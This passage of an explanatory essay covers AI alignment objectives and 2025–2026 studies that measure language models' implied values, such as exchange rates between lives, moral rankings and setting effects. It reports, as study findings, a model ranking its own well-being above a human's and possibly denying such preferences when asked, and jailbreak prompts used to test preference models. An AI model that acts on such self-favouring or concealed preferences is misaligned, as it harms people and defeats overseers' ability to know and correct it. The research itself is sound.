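Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to prevent the loss. The first is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective omits. In the first row of the table, this would stop all progress, because the squares already add up to the limit of 100. If variety and well-being started at 6 each instead of 7, revenue and interactions could rise from 1 to 3.7 each, and true value from 14 to 19.5. The designers would still need a way to detect changes in things they had found too hard to measure.

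The second way is for people to revise the objective as the system works, each time including the things that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. People must also still be able to revise the objective or switch the system off. Combining the two methods can reach the best state, but only if people know how much each thing matters at every stage.

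### What alignment researchers assume about values

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act according to human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on the subject to find out what conception of values each one used. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 82% used preferences in place of values.

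They also found that 91% of the papers didn't specify whose values a system should follow. A rare exception, on training language models to follow instructions, reported that its models matched the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

The way Smart and colleagues chose their papers probably raised some of these figures. They began with four influential papers, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and kept 94 that treated values as a central concern. Papers that cite work on learning rewards from preferences are likely to use preferences and maximise rewards, so the survey is good evidence about that line of research but weaker evidence about alignment as a whole.

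The annotators also disagreed with each other on several questions. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rows in their table average about 70%.

| Question about each paper | Agreement between annotators |
| --- | --- |
| Are values measurable? | 88.8% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 84.2% |
| Does it define value? | 75.1% |
| Does it assume one kind of value or many? | 54.0% |
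| Are values static or changing? | 51.0% |

Even 75.1% agreement is only about 8 percentage points above chance, since two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree about 67% of the time. It is therefore safer to conclude that most of these papers didn't define values than to rely on the exact figure. The finding that 53% treated values as static is much less reliable.

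Smart and colleagues argue that adopting preference optimisation commits researchers to the view that values are individual, static and all of one kind. This claim seems too strong. An engineer can use one score for training without believing that all value is one quantity, just as Anderson's justice of the peace could fine people without believing that offences can be added together. But if the engineer never says what the score stands for, nobody can tell when it has stopped being useful.

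### Separate objectives and constraints

One alternative is to keep several objectives separate. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical. Suppose an engineer scores three possible routes from 0 to 10 for safety and punctuality.

| Route | Safety | Punctuality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 2 | 9 |
| Side streets | 9 | 2 |
| Ring road | 5 | 5 |

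Whatever share of the weight goes to safety, either the motorway or the side streets score at least 5.5. The ring road always scores 5, so, like the outdoor instructor's job, it never has the highest score. But an engineer who wants the most punctual route with a safety score of at least 5 should choose it.

The weighted sum causes this problem, and a different single number would avoid it. Multiplying the two scores gives the ring road 25 and each of the other routes 18. But suppose the company requires only that safety average at least 5 over many trips. Its best policy is then to send four-sevenths of its taxis by the motorway and the rest by the side streets, for average scores of 5 for safety and 6 for punctuality. With equal weights, every mixture of those two routes scores 5.5, so the weighted sum doesn't identify the best one. With any other weights, maximising the sum sends every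 taxi by the same route.

A constraint on the average also violates the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. The company prefers the ring road to the motorway because the motorway fails the safety requirement. If the company mixes each route equally with the side streets, the ring-road mixture averages 7 for safety and 3.5 for punctuality, and the motorway mixture averages 5.5 for both. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the company now prefers the motorway mixture for its punctuality. The expected value of a single reward therefore cannot represent this goal.

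Constraints also have drawbacks, because somebody has to set the threshold. A minimum safety score of 5 rules out a route that scores 4.99, however much time it saves, and doesn't reward raising safety from 5 to 9. If the minimum applies only to the average score, the company can put some passengers at serious risk as long as others travel very safely. Passengers may reasonably object to this, because each faces the risk of their own trip, not the average.

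*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes treating the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. It looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making them worse for another. For the college chatbot, this rules out tips for campus visits, since both groups prefer essay advice. The company still has to choose between essay advice and grant information.

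The company could also give different answers to different students. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the reward depend on it. If the inference is accurate, low-income students read about the grant and the others get help with their essays. This seems the best answer to the Pell Grant problem, though a wrong inference could hide the grant from students who need it. Personalizing answers doesn't work for choices that everyone shares, such as which road gets the noise barrier.

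### Uncertainty about the objective

A preference model can estimate a range of scores for each response, and how likely each score is, instead of giving a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons favour the more helpful response and half favour the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each preference model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

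| Preference model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious method judges each response by a score near the bottom of its range, so a helpful but harmful response does badly. This caution made the difference, because when Siththaranjan and colleagues used the average of the same distribution instead, the model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. These figures are for preference models from 2023 and don't measure how often a finished chatbot gives harmful answers.

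Judging each response by its worst result doesn't help the low-income students, even if the company knows the values in their table. The lowest value is 2 for essay advice and 1 for grant information, so a cautious company still chooses essay advice. This caution protects people from serious harm, but it ignores how much some of them would gain.

### Roles and hard choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not make satisfying preferences the target. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and they want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. A good college adviser tells a student about a grant she qualifies for, even if most students would find the information dull. A chatbot that follows the same standard can mention the grant without anyone calculating the average value of doing so.

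This fits how we judge human professionals, and it avoids adding up preferences that nobody has measured. But standards also conflict. An adviser who should be both thorough and brief has to decide what to leave out, which may require judging how much each item matters. People would also have to agree on the standards, and those with more money or time could influence the negotiation more, as they do in markets. Developers may still train a system to follow the standards by scoring its responses against them, in which case they are again using a single number, now as a measure of how well the system does its job.

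Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest ways to represent gaps in a person's preferences, such as giving each option a list of scores or a range, so that a system can identify hard choices instead of hiding them in a single score. Their example is whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An AI adviser could describe what each choice involves and leave the decision to the person.

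Ranges are the riskier method, since Chang proved that they can't represent options that are on a par. A list of scores lets the system rule out some options, but it may leave unsettled some choices that anyone would find easy, as with the policies for sharing livers. The designer therefore has to decide which of the remaining choices to show people, and that again requires a view of how much each score matters.

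Asking people also takes time. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 2% of them to a person. If each of these 200 cases takes three minutes, that person has ten hours of work a day. Under that pressure, people may approve whatever the system lists first. Referring choices to people makes most sense when the choices are rare and important, and when the person deciding will live with the result.

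### The case for a single reward

Some researchers defend using a single reward by arguing that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish amounts to maximising reward. Bowling and colleagues prove only that a reward exists for goals that satisfy their axioms, and they provide an efficient procedure for finding that reward.

Rewards are also a compact way to specify an objective. A task with twenty steps and two possible actions at each has more than a million possible histories. Assigning utilities to whole histories takes one number for each, while rewarding each action at each step takes only forty numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that any practical alternative to rewards has to be similarly compact.

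Critics often point out that people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it, so inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that the goal is inconsistent. This is a good answer to evidence about mistakes, but it doesn't address the case of someone who has thought carefully about two careers and still finds neither better.

A learning system has to act even when values conflict. If it follows one written reward, people can find out how much safety it gives up for punctuality and object to that rate, which is harder to do with a long list of rules. A complete ranking also prevents swaps like those that cost the woman with two possible careers $500 a year.

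These are strong reasons to use a single reward when the people affected accept the same trade-offs and can check what the score omits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, since they object to using learned rewards beyond narrow tasks where people are willing to measure their values on a common scale. Choosing a taxi's route may be such a task, because passengers often pay to save a few minutes. Deciding how much political freedom a family should give up for material security is not, and a designer who scored that trade-off would be making the family's decision for them.

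## Tests of whether language models value things on one scale

A chatbot advising a family on whether to move abroad may favour freedom or security even if no designer specified that trade-off. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and then from raters' choices, and their answers to many separate questions could together imply a rate of exchange between such goods. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to measure these rates by studying models' choices the way economists study shoppers' choices.

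### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and having an asteroid devastate the Earth. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, and counted the answers. Here, "prefers" means only that a model picks one outcome more often than the other.

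They then fitted utilities with a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula. Each outcome X has an average utility μ(X) and a variance σ²(X), and the probability that the model picks X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ([μ(X) − μ(Y)] ÷ √[σ²(X) + σ²(Y)]),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If X's average is higher by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the formula predicts that the model will pick X 84% of the time.

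Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each choice. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

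To compare lives, they varied the number of people in an outcome and fitted a curve for each group,

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Since ln 1 is 0, b is the utility of one life, and the slope a shows how fast utility rises with the number of lives. Suppose a model's curve is 0.5 ln N for people in country A and 0.6 ln N + 1.15 for people in country B. One life in B has a utility of 1.15. N lives in A match it when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so N = e^2.3, or about 10. The exchange rate is about ten lives in A for one in B.

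With these curves, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake. A thousand lives in B have a utility of 5.29, and it takes about 39,700 lives in A to match that, so the rate is now about forty to one. The rate stays constant only if both curves have the same slope.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that it may deny such preferences if asked directly. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not describe newer ones.

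### How firm a ten-to-one rate is

A weak preference can produce a rate of ten to one. When two curves have the same slope, the rate is e^(gap/slope), where the gap is the difference between their b values. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the variances of the two outcomes add up to 1.

| Slope a | Gap in b | Lives in A that equal one in B | How often the model picks one life in B over one in A |
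| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 10 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 10 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | About 99,000 | 87% |

A shallow slope means the model hardly responds to the number of lives, like the shoppers who would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Even a slight preference for one country then produces a large exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues dropped groups whose curves fitted badly, but a shallow curve can fit well. We therefore need to know the slope to interpret a rate.

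The prompt also doesn't let the model answer that two outcomes are equally good. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as indifference. When they average over both orders, answering "A" every time counts as an even split between the two outcomes. The utilities then predict other choices much better, which supports their interpretation.

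But the averaging leaves a small preference when the model doesn't always follow the habit. Suppose a model always answers "A", the first option, when country B's life comes first, but does so only 80% of the time when country A's life comes first. On average it picks the life in country B 60% of the time. With a slope of 0.1 and variances that sum to 1, this gives an exchange rate of about thirteen to one. Offering a third answer, "equally good", would show how much of the difference between countries remains when the model can decline to rank lives.

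Mazeika and colleagues tested whether presenting the questions differently changed the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the labels and put long passages of code before the question. The utilities correlated strongly across versions. However, a correlation across a varied list depends mostly on the extreme outcomes. If five outcomes have utilities of −3, 0, 1, 1.1 and 3, swapping the third and fourth still leaves a correlation above 0.99 with the original list. The correlation could therefore stay high even if a model's ranking of American and Japanese lives changed with every version.

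Even a perfect fit would not show that a model values anything. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically makes complete and transitive choices, so a utility function can represent them exactly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in the models. Besides the fit, their evidence includes the open questions and signs that the models' internal activity encodes the utilities. If they are right, the preferences should extend to new outcomes, survive irrelevant changes and affect what the models do. Several studies from 2026 test these predictions.

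### Ladders of better outcomes

Anyone who values an outcome for some feature should generally prefer a version with more of that feature. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and added three worse and three better versions of each to make seven-rung ladders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether each rung improved on the one below, and 100 ladders passed.

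They then compared every rung with each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, and the win rates should never fall as the rungs get better. Each model produced 3,000 curves. The table shows the percentage that kept the full order.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
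| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning before answering helped five of these six models, and helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Size did not help consistently, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model with and without reasoning. This counts against the claim that larger models have more coherent values. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

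When GPT-5.4 chose between two rungs of the same ladder, it picked the higher one 99% of the time, with or without reasoning, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders. Yet when the rungs were compared with an outside statement, the higher rung often did worse than the lower one.

Failing this test is usually a milder fault than having circular preferences. Suppose rung 4 beats a statement in every trial and rung 5 beats it in 90% of them. The curve fails the test, but both rungs still beat the statement. The preferences are circular only if rung 4 beats the statement, the statement beats rung 5, and the model prefers rung 5 to rung 4. Ajayi and colleagues also found a statistically significant upward trend in 77% of curves, averaged over the sixteen model versions they tested.

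In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning kept the order most often, but only 58% of its curves had a significant upward trend, the lowest figure for any model. Many of its curves probably passed because the model preferred the statement to every rung, or every rung to the statement. That may be reasonable, since improving a minor outcome need not ever make it better than preventing a disaster. But it means we can't use these percentages alone to rank models by coherence.

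The results also varied by subject. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 kept the order in 90% of curves about life and species but only 10% of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. A single direction of improvement may also make less sense for religion, even though GPT-5.5 accepted the ladders.

Ajayi and colleagues report that the win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the models gave firm answers, but these answers were inconsistent with each other. A model that treated two options as incomparable might instead pick each about half the time, even after a small improvement to one, much as a raise did not settle the woman's choice between accounting and skydiving.

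### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. These principles make 21 pairs, which each model judged at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. For each pair, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first word of its answer.

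A set fits a weak ranking if some order of the seven principles matches the model's more probable answer for every pair. It fits a firm ranking if the model also gives each of those answers a probability of at least 90%. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a weak ranking, and 8 of those also fitted a firm one. Six of those 8 sets came from GPT-5.2.

Chance would produce far fewer than 36 rankings. If a coin decided each of the 21 pairs, there would be about 2.1 million equally likely patterns of answers, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%, or about one in 400) would form a ranking. The models' choices therefore had a great deal of structure. But a model needs a ranking every time to decide by how serious each violation is, and in 24 sets it had none.

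The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. In 26 of 30 cases, showing the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking or the circular preferences that prevented one. In one set, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm first, but ranked it second from last when the order was reversed.

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over severity levels and presentation orders, which hid most of this. After averaging, four of the five models had a ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen.

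| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x worse than y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| y worse than z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| x worse than z | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In set 1, the model usually judges x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x. In set 2, it usually reverses all three judgements. The averages give a ranking of x, y, and z, but the model does not follow that ranking in either set.

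This doesn't discredit every average. Mazeika and colleagues asked the same question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers to cancel a habit of answering "A", and they checked that this improved their predictions. But averaging over different wrongs assumes that one ranking applies to all of them, which is what Wasson and colleagues wanted to test.

The rankings had to be made with reasoning turned off, because the method needed the probabilities of the first word. Given how much reasoning helped most models with the ladders, the rankings might be steadier with it on. The wrongs within a set also differed somewhat in severity, and human raters considered the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts at every level. The average ranking may therefore reflect how bad those particular acts were rather than how much weight the models gave each principle.

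### The same choice in another setting

A chatbot usually has to choose between outcomes as part of a writing task, rather than in reply to a bare question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) presented five models with the same pairs of outcomes in five settings: a plain question, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to an AI system.

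The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from pairs of settings, because outcomes as different in severity as a nuclear war and a debt keep their order both in a school essay and on Reddit. But on average across the models, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

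Trhlik and colleagues also asked models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has a more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting significantly altered the answers in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the prompt altered them in 10% and changing the randomness of the answers in 5%. All five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more when asked the plain question than they did on average across settings, so the plain question was not a neutral baseline.

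The models' values may have stayed the same while they wrote in character. A model that drafts a Reddit post, for example, may be predicting what its user wants to post. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about the user. The distinction may matter little to someone who relies on the output. If an organisation checks a model's trade-offs with plain questions and then uses it to write news articles, it hasn't checked the trade-offs the model makes when writing articles.

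### Preferences as incentives

If a person says she cares about saving whales, we expect her to act on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models over political policies and over saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities and animals of different species. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit, which supports this part of Mazeika and colleagues' work.

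The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for a pretend competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model ranked high, and the other used one it ranked low. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

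| Difference between the two prompts | Side whose win rate is shown | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not | Urged to do well | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The range of uncertainty, from 48.7% to 53.6%, is consistent with at most a small effect. Urging the models to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were able to write better.

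The last row shows that models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequences in the prompt did affect their work in some cases. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so safety training may explain this result better than the fitted utilities do.

The experiment is good evidence that these preferences don't act as incentives for writing, but weaker evidence that the models have no such preferences. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a charity she admires and one she finds pointless, yet we can still learn something about her values from where she chooses to donate. The competition didn't test the case that would be more worrying, where a model has to make the choice itself, for example by deciding which patients a clinic should call first.

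### Dollars as a common unit

Since the outcomes included money, we could try to express a model's other judgements in dollars. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at 0, divided the utility of averting a death by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, and compared this ratio across settings. The largest ratio was 1.89 times the smallest for the median pair of this kind, and 2.47 times for the median pair among all outcomes.

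They conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one setting to another. That would follow only if twice the money always had twice the utility. Suppose instead that utility rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in the sum, so that $1 million has a utility of 6. Averting a death is then worth $1 million if its utility is 6, but about $219 billion if its utility is 1.89 times as large, or 11.34. The ratios vary with the setting, but they don't measure how much the dollar values vary.

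Mazeika and colleagues tested models' patience by offering them $1,000 now or a different amount after a delay of one to sixty months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kn), where n is the delay in months. If k is 0.1 per month, a dollar in one year counts for 45 cents and a dollar in five years for 14 cents. At a constant discount rate that also gave 45 cents after one year, a dollar in five years would count for only 2 cents. Larger models' answers fit the hyperbolic curve better, and Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that these models give considerable weight to the future.

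Interest and rising prices could explain some of these answers, as they could for the student who compared a dollar next week with larger sums later. Unlike the student, a model that chooses $1,000 in a prompt gets no money and gives up nothing, so it has no marginal utility of money for us to divide by. Its answers may describe what people typically say about money, and they might predict its financial advice, but they aren't willingness to pay in the economist's sense.

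### Price and wrongdoing

If a model used one general sense of "good" for everything, its judgements of price and morality might influence each other. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested for this in *Value Entanglement* using 17 acts, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They wrote four versions of each act, varying the price of an object mentioned in it that had no bearing on the act's morality. In the kidney donation, the donor notices a nurse's watch, which is a cheap Casio, a Seiko, an Omega or a Patek Philippe.

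Models rated the object's economic value from −10 (near $0) to +10 (over $1 million). The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed people's moral ratings of the acts, and how closely they followed the logarithm of the object's retail price.

| Model | Correlation with morality of the act | Correlation with retail price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.45 |
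| Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated objects as more valuable when the act was kinder, and its value ratings followed morality much more closely than price. The models' moral ratings, however, agreed closely with people's and had almost no correlation with the object's price. The experiment therefore gives no sign that these models treat expensive things as morally better. In a system that advises a clinic on whom to treat, that confusion would be more dangerous than treating morally better things as more valuable.

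Part of the effect may come from the instruction to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good involved", which a weak model could read as a request to rate the whole sentence. The scale, from −10 to +10, also suits good and bad acts better than prices, which are never negative. Some sentences also mention more than one thing of value. In one, a woman carrying a handbag buys a new phone, and in another, someone wearing a particular pair of shoes spends their retirement savings on clean water. A model that counted the savings would rate the generous act higher without confusing price with morality.

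Cho and colleagues compared the ratings with retail prices and did not ask people the economic question, so we don't know whether people would make the same mistake. Their grammar test is stronger because people did rate those sentences. People's ratings of grammar and morality had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. That model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children a grammar score of −3.77, and gave a sentence about funding clean water 9.29 even though it contained an error.

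Cho and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity while the models rated the objects. They averaged the activity over 48 sentences about good acts, subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad acts, and reversed each model's activity along the resulting direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This is good evidence that moral content was interfering with the ratings, but the question may also have been ambiguous. If a model processed it as a question about the whole sentence, disrupting the model's representation of morality would also improve its ratings. Asking "What would this watch cost in a shop, in dollars?" would help to settle this. Large commercial models did not show the effect in their ratings, so the original question was apparently clear enough for them.

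### Values worth having

A model could pass all these tests and still have terrible values. The man who lives to harm his rival has steady preferences that extend to new cases and motivate him strongly. Greater consistency would make a model easier to predict, but it would also make a model with bad preferences pursue them more reliably.

Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public. To simulate an assembly, they had a larger language model play six Americans for each question, using profiles drawn from census data, and vote on two outcomes as each of them. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority on 73.2% of questions before it was trained on the votes, and on 90.6% of unseen questions afterwards.

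This shows that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, at least in a small model. The target was one model's guess about what Americans would say. A real assembly would be a better authority, but votes between pairs of outcomes don't record how much each outcome matters to each voter, as with the students who needed the Pell Grant.

An assembly of Americans might also prefer American lives to Japanese ones. A utilitarian would say that they were wrong, because lives should trade one for one. She would also object to equal exchange rates between countries if the value of saving N people in each country were 0.5 ln N, because saving a second person would then add 0.35 and saving a hundredth only 0.005. Someone who thinks a government owes more to its own citizens might accept unequal rates in a system that advises ministers, but not in one that advises an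 international charity. Measuring the model's rates more accurately would not settle this disagreement.
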